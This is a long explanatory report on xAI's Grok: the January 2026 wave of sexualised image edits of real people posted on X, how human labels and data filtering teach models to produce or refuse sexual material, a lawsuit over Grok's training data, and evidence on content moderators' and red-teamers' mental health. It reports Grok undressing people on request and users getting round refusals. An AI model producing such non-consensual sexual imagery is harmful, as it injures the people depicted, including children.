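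xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment on the suit, and no answer from them and no ruling had come to light by early December 2026. The dispute last surfaced in October, when a former xAI engineer, evidently Kim, testified about Grok's risks and his dismissal at a New York City Council hearing, as Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*, reports.

### The images of January 2026

According to Fortune (2026), Grok Imagine had offered a "spicy" setting for adult content since 2025, but in a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use photographs of real people. In December, xAI built its editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could now reply to a stranger's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Within weeks, users were doing this on an enormous scale.

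The New York Times (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of them, or 41 percent, contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that studies online abuse, used a statistical model to estimate that there were about three million sexualised images over eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its total is higher partly because it covered a longer period and also counted images of men and children. Both estimates define "sexualised" broadly enough to include pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, so neither is a count of nude or illegal images.

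Musk said in January that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and xAI would immediately fix the bug if clever prompts got round this. His denial does not strictly conflict with the Center's figure, since a picture can sexualise a child in a bikini without showing the child naked. It is harder to reconcile with what workers had told Business Insider four months earlier, though they did not suggest that their flags reached Musk.

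Some of his staff were less categorical. When a user complained on 1 January that a feature for showing people in bikinis should not work on children, an xAI employee thanked them and wrote that the team was looking into tightening its guardrails, according to KEYT, a Californian television station. The next day Grok's account posted that xAI had identified "lapses in safeguards". The employee's reply is better evidence than Grok's post, which got much more attention in news reports, because a chatbot writes what its users prompt it to write.

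California's attorney general sent xAI a letter on 16 January demanding that it stop the creation and distribution of such images (California Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). In November the company told Rankin that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

The form's connection with all this is indirect. The closest link is a worker on Grok's image generator who was allowed to label nude images. Beginning in the spring of 2025, this person often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. The estimate is one worker's impression, based on the requests they happened to see. Still, while xAI was asking staff to accept exposure to sexual content, at least one of them was already seeing, on a smaller scale, the behavior at issue in the January scandal. Some of it was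 also visible to the public. A post on X that June about Grok's willingness to alter women's photographs drew more than 27 million views, and Common Sense Media (2026), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, dates the use of Grok's X account for sexual deepfakes to that summer.

Tutors did not decide to put image editing on X, and no one has shown that their labels taught Grok to undress people. A model that can replace a coat with a raincoat can probably replace it with a bikini unless something stops it. Grok stood out in January because anyone could use it easily and it replied in public. David Thiel, formerly chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that it was "completely unlike how any other image altering (AI) service works". xAI could have made different product decisions even if its tutors had labelled the same material.

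### Downloads and sexual use

Grok's app became more popular during the scandal. Its average daily downloads were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January 2026 than on the same days in December, according to figures from the market research firm Sensor Tower that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. The app also reached the top ten on Apple's chart of free apps, where it had once ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT.

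Some of the new users surely came for the sexual images. Others may have come because the app was suddenly widely covered in the news, or because Musk was promoting a new version of the model in the same weeks. Downloads don't show how many people came for each reason, or whether they kept using the app.

In June 2026, Grace Kay and Theo Wayt reported in The Information, a technology news site, that two recent xAI employees estimated that sexual and other explicit activity, including pornographic images and videos and adult role-play, made up well over half of Grok's overall traffic. Gruber (2026) reproduces the passage on his blog, and *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) reports the same estimate. Kay and Wayt attribute much of the consumer demand for Grok's video tools to its looser content rules, and note that SpaceX did not mention this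 when it promoted the tools' popularity before selling its shares to the public.

The traffic figure is two employees' estimate, and its significance depends heavily on what they meant by traffic. If they meant data or computing power, a few people making videos could account for more of it than many people asking text questions. Even a much lower share would mean that sexual content had become a large part of Grok's business by the summer of 2026. The employees who received the form a year earlier had guessed that xAI might follow user demand. The traffic figures don't show whether the company already expected so much demand for sexual content or discovered it only after building Ani and opening up its image tools.

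## How human labels teach a model to produce or refuse sexual material

A tutor who reviews pornography may be helping to build a chatbot that produces it or one that blocks it. The result depends on what the tutor records about each item and what the company trains with those records.

### Four uses of one picture

Suppose a user asks a company's chatbot to draw a tarantula on a pillow, and the request and finished picture go to a worker who is afraid of spiders. The company can use this material in four ways, and the worker will probably have to look at the spider in all of them.

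A label can keep an item out of the training data. If a worker presses "skip" on a picture, the model learns nothing from it, but keeps what it learned from other pictures. For example, a model that has already learned from ten thousand pictures of spiders on the web will still draw spiders if workers skip new ones.

The company can also use the picture to train a classifier, a separate model that sorts content. The worker labels the tarantula "spider" and the next picture, of a crab, "not a spider". After enough of these labels, the classifier can estimate how likely a new picture is to contain a spider, and the company can block anything above, say, 80 percent. This doesn't change the chatbot, which still draws the tarantula, but the user sees the picture only if the classifier misses it.

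To teach the chatbot to refuse, the company shows the worker a drawing of a tarantula and a polite refusal to draw spiders, both replies to the same request. The company instructs her to choose the refusal. After training on many such choices, the chatbot usually declines, though it may still be able to draw a spider if someone gets around the refusal.

The company may instead use labels to improve the model's pictures of spiders. The worker writes a caption, such as "brown tarantula on a white pillow, seen from above", which helps the model connect words with what is in the picture. She may also compare two pictures of tarantulas and choose the one that shows eight legs rather than seven.

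A warning about spiders would be accurate whether the company's customers loved spiders or couldn't bear them, so the worker couldn't tell from it which was true. But the time she spends looking would depend on the task, because she can skip a spider in a second but has to study it to write a caption. A long, grave warning is therefore a poor fit for a job that consists mostly of skipping, and xAI's form suggests that tutors would do more with the material than pass over it.

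### How a choice becomes a score

Engineers call learning from choices between two replies preference learning. In the usual version, the company trains a second model to give each reply a score, written r, so that the scores predict which reply workers will choose. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is:

P(worker prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here P is a probability and e is a constant, about 2.718. Only the difference between the scores matters. The formula gives A a 50 percent chance of being picked if the scores are equal, and about 88 percent if A is two points ahead. If the scores are equal and the worker picks A, training raises A's score a little and lowers B's, so that the formula gives her choice a higher probability. The company then trains the chatbot to write replies that score well. Some methods use the same formula to adjust the chatbot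 directly, without a separate scoring model.

If A is the refusal and B is the tarantula response, a worker told to prefer refusals raises A's score, and a worker told to prefer whatever the user asked for raises B's. The formula has no term for subject matter, sexual or otherwise. xAI's missing labelling guidelines matter so much because the company's instructions to its workers determine which response's score rises.

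The replies shown to reviewers matter too, because reviewers can't choose a refusal if both replies are pictures. The A.V. Club's *Microsoft contracts humans to review Copilot’s creepiest images*, which draws on internal documents that 404 Media reviewed in 2026, describes this kind of work. The reviewers, whom Microsoft did not hire to moderate content, compare two versions of a picture made by Copilot and decide which better follows the user's request. Many of the requests are sexual. One reviewer complained of having to judge which model had "generated the appropriate bust size".

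If Microsoft trains on their choices, Copilot will get better at sexual pictures, even if the company only wanted a model that follows instructions. This weakens one inference that former xAI employees might draw, that labels which improve sexual content show a plan to sell it. Such labels can come out of a general rating queue at a company with no such plan. They are better evidence of a plan if the company sought the material out or changed a rule to let it in.

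### What xAI's tutors were teaching Grok

xAI did change a rule when it dropped its instruction to skip sexual material. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, the instruction had been meant to avoid teaching Grok to make such material.

If xAI worried that tutors would teach Grok to make sexual content by reviewing it, the tutors' labels were presumably used to train Grok itself, because labels that only train a classifier cannot teach an image generator to draw anything. If the labels were still used to train Grok after the rule changed, those on nude images probably made it better at generating such images.

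xAI could have redirected the labels to its filters when it changed the rule, or told tutors to rate refusals higher, but no published account mentions either. Grok was still undressing people on request in January 2026, so if the labels were meant to teach refusal, they had not done so. Better production is the likelier purpose for images, but it remains an inference from a remembered reason.

Audio is different because the human label is a transcript, and a model learns to recognise speech from many recordings paired with their transcripts. A text classifier also depends on speech recognition, because it can't block a spoken request until the request has been transcribed. Transcribing explicit recordings could therefore help a model either produce sexual material or refuse it. Even Project Rabbit's semi-pornographic scripts could have been used to train speech recognition if staff read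 them aloud, because each script would serve as the transcript.

Of all the reported tasks, the audio work best fits training a model to produce sexual material, based on what people said the work was for. Besides the account a manager gave the Post, Storyboard18 writes that staff on Project Rabbit processed adult material to refine the chatbot's responses, which goes beyond recognising what users had said. A company can refine responses by training a model on transcripts of the kind of conversation it wants, so that the model learns to continue in the same way.

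Part of xAI's instructions for rating written chat is public. Under the training document's rule against moralising, tutors give a lower score to a response that lectures the user, but the rule doesn't determine how they should score a plain "I can't help with that". The published parts don't include a separate rule for sexual requests, though tutors may have had one.

Storyboard18 also reports that staff had to review hundreds of explicit images, videos and audio files "to refine the model". That could mean teaching Grok to produce such material, to refuse requests for it, or both.

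Tutors had far fewer options with illegal images. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn, explains that AI developers generally may not access CSAM or train on it. There are narrow exceptions, some for training detection tools. Flagging such an image for xAI to quarantine was therefore a way to keep it out of training, and almost the only thing a tutor could properly do with it.

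### The filter that OpenAI built with workers in Kenya

OpenAI's work with the outsourcing company Sama shows how much terrible material people may have to read to help build a product that is supposed to block it. Starting in November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of text snippets to Kenya, according to an extract from TIME's investigation published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre in *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023). Some described child sexual abuse, torture and murder in graphic detail. In an interview for Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, the reporter who investigated the project says workers read the snippets and sorted them by type, such as violence or sexual abuse.

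TIME's *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* reports that OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that would check ChatGPT's output and catch toxic text before the user saw it. The detector could also help remove such text from the data used to train later models. In the spider example, a worker would label a few thousand pictures, the classifier would learn from those labels, and software would then leave out millions more pictures that nobody has to look at.

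Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic* (2023) reports that OpenAI confirmed the Kenyan workers had helped build a tool for tagging problematic content. It says they were paid between $1.32 and $2 an hour, a small fraction of what xAI's tutors earned.

Sama later began a pilot project for OpenAI labeling pictures, some of them illegal under American law. Windows Central's *The human cost behind ChatGPT is worse than you think* reports that these labels, too, were meant for filtering, and that Sama soon cancelled all its work for OpenAI. Sama cited concern about the content and the law, but its employees heard that the reason was bad publicity from an earlier TIME investigation of its moderation work for Facebook.

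The Kenyan snippets were at least as disturbing as most of what xAI's tutors have described, but the purpose of labeling them was to keep such material away from users. Anyone who had seen only a warning form from that project could have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT was being trained to produce it. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes a similar waiver, given to a contract worker who was training Google's AI to filter out hateful, violent and abusive content, which acknowledged that the work could harm her mental health.

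The two cases differ in the evidence about the labels' purpose. OpenAI confirmed what its labels were for, but xAI has not explained its own. The people who have talked about xAI's audio work describe a chatbot learning to take part in sexual conversation.

### Why experts want adult material kept apart from images of children

A company that wants its model to produce adult content faces a further difficulty, because image models can combine things that appear only separately in their training data. A model trained on pictures of horses and pictures of hats can draw a horse in a hat. For the same reason, a model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children might produce images of child sexual abuse even if its training data contained none.

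Kale and colleagues call this concept fusion and demonstrated it with a harmless substitute. They trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people in glasses. The models could then generate blonde people wearing glasses, although no training picture showed both. This worked once the training data contained enough pictures of each kind.

Child-safety organisations therefore recommend that developers avoid combining adult sexual content and images of children in the same training data, which they can do by removing either one. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend, among other things, removing images of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow the two organisations' recommendations, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against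 Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

xAI's decision to divide Project Rabbit into an adult branch and a children's branch resembles this advice, but it may not amount to the same thing. Dividing the work determines which tutor hears which recording. If xAI then trained one model on the output of both branches, the material came together again at the point that matters. The accounts of the project don't establish whether it did. The experiments also concern pictures, and a voice model might behave differently.

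### How far filtering removes an ability

Filtering training data works well for some kinds of knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build language models that knew little about the biology relevant to biological weapons. They searched for documents on the subject by keyword, in some versions had a classifier check the doubtful ones, and trained models from scratch on the rest. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the subject and no worse on unrelated ones. They also withstood more than ten times as much retraining on the missing subject as models given safeguards after training. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training. But the models could still use the dangerous information if someone supplied it in the conversation.

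In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a stand-in for an unwanted subject. Removing individual tokens (words or parts of words) from the training data reduced a model's medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it harmed other abilities less. The effect grew with model size, and in the largest models the filtering slowed progress in medicine by a factor of about 7,000, measured in computing power. These models could still learn to respond properly to medical questions. If that carries over to sexual content, a company would not have to train a model on pornography before teaching it to refuse requests for it.

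*DETER* (2026), which reviews this research, notes Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering works less well if it starts later in training. xAI's old instruction to skip sexual material also came late, because tutors usually label data for a model that has already learned from an enormous quantity of text and pictures. Grok may have learned to produce sexual material from that earlier data. The instruction could keep tutors from improving Grok's sexual content, but it could hardly remove what Grok had already learned. Nobody outside xAI knows how much sexual material the earlier training data contained.

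*DETER* also tests whether developers can use unwanted data during training to make it harder to teach a model that subject later. If they can, leaving the material out may not always be the cautious choice. A developer taking this approach would need to keep a collection of the material it wanted the model not to learn.

The results for images are less encouraging. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in collections of captioned pictures, and the best found 94 percent. At that rate, a collection of billions of pictures would still include millions of children after filtering. The researchers then trained image models on filtered data and asked people to judge the results, using a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for abusive material. Filtering made a picture of a child wearing glasses only slightly harder to get, although the children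 in the pictures looked at least six years older. It also weakened the models in other ways, such as making it harder to get a picture of a playground. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering out children gives limited protection when a company keeps its model on its own servers, and none once other people can download and retrain the model.

One likely reason for the difference is that a language model can't easily reconstruct a missing laboratory technique from unrelated text, while an image model can combine familiar parts into new pictures. Removing a part completely does prevent this. Creţu and colleagues mention an earlier model that couldn't draw people at all after its makers removed every picture of a person from the training data, though few customers would want such a model. Removing less is less effective. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, a widely used image generator,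 left out the pictures with the highest automatic scores for explicitness, but other researchers found that the model still produced sexual content.

Researchers can't lawfully make CSAM to test a model, so it is hard to know how much filtering would be enough. Kale and colleagues consider it an open problem whether removing even 99.9 percent of the illegal images from a dataset would stop a model from learning to produce them. American developers either test with substitutes or avoid such testing.

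If xAI wants Grok to produce nudity, it can't remove all the adult material from the training data, and filtering out images of children misses many of them. It therefore has to rely heavily on refusals and classifiers. A decision to sell adult content would thus increase both the labelling that improves sexual material and the labelling that restrains it, and a tutor might do both in the same week.

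### The lawsuit over Grok's training data

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse filed a proposed class action in the federal court in San Jose over material that may have reached Grok without any tutor reviewing it. According to Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026), she alleges that xAI's training data included abuse material and that xAI then trained Grok on images it had generated. This could create a cycle in which a model makes an abusive image, learns from it, and becomes more likely to make another.

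Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026) reports that the complaint relies partly on xAI's terms of service, which it argues make public posts on X and Grok's own output training data by default. Grok posted many of its pictures on X, so on this argument an abusive picture could enter the training data twice, once as a post and once as Grok's output. The complaint adds that deleting the picture later wouldn't solve the problem, because it is technically difficult to remove one example's influence from a model already trained on it.

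xAI's terms allow it to train on such posts, but they don't show that it trained on any particular one, since a company may collect everything and then filter. The survivor's older images should have been easy to filter out. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* reports that they have well-known hash values, which are digital fingerprints that a company can check automatically. If those images did enter the training data, xAI either didn't run that check or ran it badly. New images made by Grok would have had no such fingerprint, so the alleged cycle is more technically plausible than the claim about the originals. Evidence for either would have to come from xAI's records.

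She is seeking damages for a class that could include thousands of people, and an order that xAI stop generating such material and destroy what it has made. xAI did not reply to CyberScoop's request for comment on the suit. In a separate case against users it accuses of misusing Grok, according to Tech Times UK, the company put its 2026 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children at over 73,000 and said that at least 244 arrests had followed from them. In November, responding to the suits by Virginia and Oregon, it told Rankin that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and had no place in Grok. xAI did not say in either statement what Grok was trained on.

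## What the work does to people, and whether a warning helps

In the waiver, xAI warned staff that the material might disturb or traumatise them and cause them stress. Researchers have not published a study of xAI's tutors, so the closest evidence comes from content moderators, who review users' posts and remove those that break a platform's rules. That evidence leaves little doubt that such work distresses many people, but it is much less clear how often it traumatises them in the psychiatric sense.

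### Surveys and clinical interviews

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 moderators at one international company. About 24 percent reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores that clinicians associate with depression. Earlier surveys, which recruited anonymous volunteers online, had found moderate to severe distress in about 35 percent. People harmed by the job may be more likely to answer an open survey, which would raise that figure. Self-selection matters less in the 2025 survey because about four in five of the company's moderators took part. But these participants were younger and newer to the job than the earlier volunteers, and more of them lived in Asia, which could also explain the lower figure.

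Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. That is roughly 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The gap was about 0.7 standard deviations for secondary trauma, which is symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. However, the moderators judged for themselves which content was distressing, and someone who is already anxious or depressed may find more of it distressing. Some of the gap could therefore exist because distress led moderators to report more exposure.

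For *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave questionnaires to 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About 26 percent scored high enough for probable PTSD and nearly half for probable depression, though a high score is not a diagnosis. On average, the moderators reported 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks.

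The same researchers then studied 45 people around Seattle, 19 of them moderators. The other 26 labelled data or did technical support and did not expect to see distressing content. Five of the moderators scored in the range for PTSD on the questionnaire. When trained interviewers assessed the same 19 people, they found current PTSD in one, and in none of the comparison group. One case in 19 is too few to give a reliable rate, but it suggests that the questionnaire figures are much too high if read as diagnoses. It is also close to the roughly 4 percent of people who develop PTSD after a potentially traumatic event, according to an estimate cited by Gauthier and colleagues.

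They also report a difference of 1.5 standard deviations between the groups in the severity of PTSD symptoms, as rated by interviewers. That would be a very large difference, but much of it probably comes from the method. Interviewers rated these symptoms only in people who had been through an event that counts as traumatic under the American diagnostic manual, so a labeller who had nightmares about a divorce would have scored zero. All 19 moderators qualified through their work, but only one of the 26 comparison workers qualified at all, and the other 25 appear to have been averaged in as zeros. The moderators themselves averaged only about 5 points out of 80.

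The evidence on depression is somewhat stronger. Three of the 19 moderators had a current mood disorder and none of the comparison workers did, though the groups no longer differed significantly three months later. Eleven moderators had suffered major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 comparison workers. Nobody had examined the moderators before they took the job, so some may already have been depressed. A sample this small can also produce odd results, such as the comparison workers being more likely to drink at hazardous levels.

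The hours a moderator spent each day on distressing material did not predict PTSD or depression in either of Gauthier and colleagues' samples. This seems to contradict Spence and DeMarco, but they compared people who saw such content daily with people who seldom did. Most of Gauthier and colleagues' moderators saw it for about four hours a day or less, perhaps because their employers had set limits, so there was little variation to study. Habitual negative thoughts were the best predictor of both conditions, but this finding has limited value because a person who often thinks "I'm a loser" may already be showing a symptom of depression. Moderators who thought their employer took wellbeing seriously were less depressed.

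Few studies have followed moderators from before they started the work. *Wellbeing-Centered UX (2025)* notes the shortage of long-term research and compares moderators with emergency dispatchers, journalists and social workers, whose jobs also expose them to other people's trauma and raise their risk of PTSD symptoms. People in those jobs often speak with victims or go to the scene, and few of them see hundreds of items a day, so the comparison could overstate or understate the risk to moderators.

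### The diagnoses in Kenya

The most alarming figures come from a lawsuit in Nairobi against Meta and Sama, the contractor that also labelled text for OpenAI. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 former Facebook moderators in the case volunteered for a psychological assessment. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, classed 81 percent of the volunteers as having severe PTSD. The moderators had worked for Sama between 2019 and 2023, and Kanyanya said they were exposed daily to videos of murder, suicide, sexual violence and child abuse.

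These numbers cannot show how common PTSD is among moderators in general. People who are ill have more reason to join a lawsuit than people who are well, and those who joined knew that a diagnosis would help their case. There was no comparison group. Sama also made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023, and losing a job can worsen mental health, so in diagnoses made afterwards it is hard to separate the effects of the videos from those of the dismissal.

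Selection explains only part of this, though. Even if every claimant who did not attend the assessment had been healthy, about 63 percent of the whole group would still have had severe PTSD, provided the diagnoses are right. The illness also seems to have lasted. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that many were still in a precarious emotional state about a year after they stopped moderating.

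Some accounts overstate the figures. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the case, told CNN that the work had traumatised "100 percent" of hundreds of moderators tested, although Kanyanya assessed 144. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* describes more than 140 people with diagnoses of severe PTSD and other disorders, which readers could easily take to mean that all of them had severe PTSD.

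*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, renewed calls in November for compensation and tighter rules on outsourcing. Meta has declined to discuss the medical reports while the case continues.

The Seattle count of one diagnosis among 19 people and the Nairobi count of well over a hundred can both be accurate. More than half of the Seattle moderators earned at least $90,000 a year, and all were still working, so anyone the job had badly harmed would probably have left before the study. The Kenyan group had lost their jobs and gone to court over it. xAI's tutors were closer to the Seattle moderators in pay, but their job security was closer to that of the Kenyan group.

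### Kinds of material and kinds of task

xAI's form put sexual, violent and "other" disturbing content in one list, and most research on moderators does much the same. About 90 percent of the international moderators whom Gauthier and colleagues surveyed had handled pornography, but two-thirds had also handled the abuse of children and two-thirds terrorism. Their symptoms therefore cannot show what pornography would do to someone who saw nothing worse.

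The diagnostic manual allows for PTSD from "repeated or extreme exposure to aversive details" of traumatic events, including exposure through a screen if it is part of a person's job. Recordings of rape or child abuse fit that description, but recordings of consensual sex between adults do not. Eight hours of pornography might bore, embarrass or repel a tutor, strain their marriage or offend their religious convictions, but it would not ordinarily support a diagnosis of PTSD.

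Pictures that Grok made are harder to classify, because an invented scene of abuse does not show a real event. That may matter less to the person looking at it, because the picture can be just as vivid, the tutor may be unable to tell whether it is real, and someone did request it. "Traumatizing" is therefore a fair word for part of what xAI's tutors encountered, chiefly the CSAM and the depictions of sexual violence, but it overstates much of the rest.

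What the worker has to do with the material probably matters too. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) discusses red-teamers, who test AI models by trying to get harmful output from them. Unlike a moderator, who looks at what somebody else has made, a red-teamer may have to play a white supremacist or an abuser, coax the model into producing something vile, write it up and start again. The paper argues that taking part carries risks that watching does not. It mentions moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs.

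Their case rests on analogies. American veterans who killed in war have more PTSD symptoms than other veterans, even after researchers allow for how much violence each saw. Actors who played depressed patients for medical students began to notice similar symptoms in themselves. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants who gave electric shocks to a computer-generated woman showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. The signs were weaker when she communicated only by text.

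Typing a prompt is very different from killing someone, and the virtual experiment measured stress during a session, not illness afterwards. Pendse and colleagues did not survey red-teamers themselves, but they cite interviews in which red-teamers described nightmares, guilt and intrusive thoughts, and those who were better at the work said they felt worse about themselves. They also acknowledge that red-teamers in a study by the AI company Anthropic felt positive about their tasks.

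Of the tasks at xAI, reading semi-pornographic scripts was the closest to role-play. Transcribing audio falls between reading those scripts and looking at a picture. The tutor doesn't act a part but has to listen to every word and may have to replay unclear ones, whereas someone sorting images can look away once the category is obvious. Nobody seems to have measured how much difference this makes.

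The purpose of the work could matter too. Pendse and colleagues suggest that employers help red-teamers see themselves as protecting the public, since a sense of purpose seems to guard trauma therapists against exhaustion. A tutor who flags CSAM for quarantine can see the job that way, but one who is making Grok better at sexual conversation cannot, though someone who sees nothing wrong with erotica may not need to. If moral injury is a real risk in this work, the same recording could trouble one tutor more than another because of what each believed the company would do with it.

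### What xAI's workers described

The workers who spoke to Business Insider described disgust and unease. Tangermann quotes a former worker who quit over the amount of upsetting material: "You have to have thick skin to work here". Another, shocked at how many users were looking for sexual material involving children, said, "It actually made me sick". According to Storyboard18, a tutor on Project Rabbit told Business Insider that users asked for things the tutor would not have been comfortable typing into Google.

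None of the published accounts mentions a diagnosis, and the workers who spoke to reporters may not be typical. But their accounts show that the form's milder words, "disturbing" and "psychological stress", were accurate for some staff.

Several workers also said they felt they were "eavesdropping" on users' sexual conversations, which is a different complaint from distress at the content. A tutor could be at ease with sexual talk and still feel ashamed to listen to a stranger who believed that only a machine could hear. Moderators have less cause to feel this about public posts, and the surveys of moderators do not measure it. xAI's form could not have helped much, because it warned tutors about the content without telling users that a person might be listening.

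### What a warning can do

People warn others about unpleasant things mainly so they can prepare or stay away. Psychologists have tested both uses with trigger warnings, the short notices that some lecturers and websites put before distressing material. In a typical experiment, half the participants see a warning before a disturbing text, picture or film, and the researchers compare how the two groups feel.

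*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of studies on such warnings. The warnings did not change how bad people felt once they saw the material, but they did make people more anxious beforehand. They also did not reliably lead people to avoid the material, and in some conditions people became more likely to look.

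So there is little reason to think that a sentence about trauma would have made the first bad recording easier for a tutor to bear. But these experiments usually last less than an hour and involve one or a few items, and participants can easily leave, whereas a tutor faces the material for months. Over months, a warning might at least help a tutor recognise bad dreams as an effect of the job and ask for help earlier, which the experiments were too short to detect. It might also prolong the anxious waiting, because a tutor on general labelling who knows that an explicit request could come at any time may spend all day waiting for one.

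xAI's situation is closer to the one studied in research on realistic job previews, in which an employer tells applicants about the bad parts of a job as well as the good. *Effects of Realistic Job Previews on Multiple Organizational Outcomes* (Phillips, 1998) combined 40 studies and found that people who received such a preview expected less of the job and were slightly less likely to leave it. *Mechanisms Linking Realistic Job Previews with Turnover* (Earnest, Allen and Landis, 2011) concluded that previews work largely by making the employer seem honest.

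These studies concern real jobs over realistic periods, but they mostly measure whether people stay, which is little evidence of the well-being of those who do. They also deal mainly with applicants, whereas xAI sent its form to existing employees. The personnel note about asking job candidates is closer to what the researchers studied.

Moderation companies already preview the job for candidates and have them sign an acknowledgement. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), who work for the outsourcing company TaskUs, describe its hiring process in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. Candidates take a psychological screening test, discuss what the role involves, and acknowledge that they are willing to do it. Since every moderator in the study went through this process, the results cannot show whether it helped.

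A better warning would probably involve another person. Pendse and colleagues describe how journalists who handle graphic footage are advised to talk beforehand to someone who has seen similar material, find out which details tend to stay in the mind, and imagine themselves coping. The conversation takes an hour of a colleague's time and, unlike a form, gives the newcomer someone to go back to.

### Measures that reduce exposure

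A company can make the material less vivid by blurring it or showing it in black and white. Savio and colleagues cite several studies in which these changes reduced moderators' negative feelings without slowing them down. Meta told Stockwell that its moderators can adjust their review tool in both ways, but it is unclear how many of the Kenyan claimants had that option or used it.

How much blurring would help xAI's tutors depends on the task. A tutor can usually tell from a blurred picture whether to mark it "nude", but not which of two nude pictures looks more lifelike. Blurring therefore protects tutors least when their work is to improve a model's sexual images. For audio, software could produce a rough transcript for a tutor to correct, which would reduce the listening, though the tutor would still have to do some if the transcript was poor.

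In one experiment that Savio and colleagues describe, researchers tried to make the work easier on moderators by showing them cute or awe-inspiring pictures during breaks. But those with more than two years' experience reported more stress than before, perhaps because the pictures seemed an inadequate response to what they had been looking at.

Shorter hours on the worst material make sense if daily exposure does harm. The gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between daily and less frequent exposure suggests that cutting exposure to once a week might help more than shortening each day's shift, but this is a guess from a correlation, since none of these studies assigned moderators to different hours. The evidence for rotating people between tasks is weaker still. Gauthier and colleagues recommend that moderators move to other tasks for weeks or months when they tire, and Pendse and colleagues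 borrow a similar idea from social work, where managers vary the cases each person handles. Neither team tested it on moderators. Rotation would have been easy in principle at xAI, since most tutors' tasks had nothing to do with sex, but it would have exposed more people to the material, each for less time.

There is more research on counselling, and it shows modest benefits. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their employer's wellbeing service had somewhat less secondary trauma, but were no less distressed overall. Use of the service explained only about 3 percent of the variation in trauma scores. Worries about confidentiality were much more strongly linked with distress, explaining about 16 percent of the variation. Distressed people may simply worry more, but people may also say little to a counsellor who might report to their boss. Still, 61 percent of the moderators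 said the service made them feel heard or valued, and 40 percent thought it had improved their mental health.

TaskUs gives its moderators paid time during their shifts for sessions on coping with stress. Savio and colleagues followed 311 of them for up to 16 months of employment. Average secondary traumatic stress stayed at about 21 on a scale from 10 to 50, and burnout rose slightly. The steady stress scores are encouraging, but only 131 people remained at the last measurement, and the researchers could not tell whether the others had quit, declined the survey or joined too late to complete it. If those who suffered most had left, the average would look steady anyway. The study also had no comparison group that went without the programme.

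Many people who label data could not get such help. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the nonprofit TechEquity, found that only 23 percent had health insurance from their employer. The survey circulated on social media and through workers' networks, so it may over-represent discontented workers. xAI's full-time tutors were better off in this respect, at least in the countries where the company offered insurance.

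An opt-out protects the person who uses it more completely than any of these measures, since a recording cannot harm someone who never opens it. Trials of opting out are hard to find, and the benefit would depend on how easily workers could do it. A tutor may decide to put up with the material if avoiding it means explaining to a manager why sexual violence is a problem, rather than pressing a button to get a different task. The former xAI worker who quit avoided the material by giving up the job.

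## How the form compares with those given to other workers

Companies had been asking workers to sign documents about disturbing material for years before xAI did. Accenture and GlobalLogic, two contractors that supply workers for Google's products, each issued one, and Google has its own rules for how contractors should treat people who review such material. In spring 2025, when it issued the waiver, xAI also gave staff in the same department a form about tutors' faces and voices, which did not concern disturbing material.

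### Accenture's acknowledgement of PTSD

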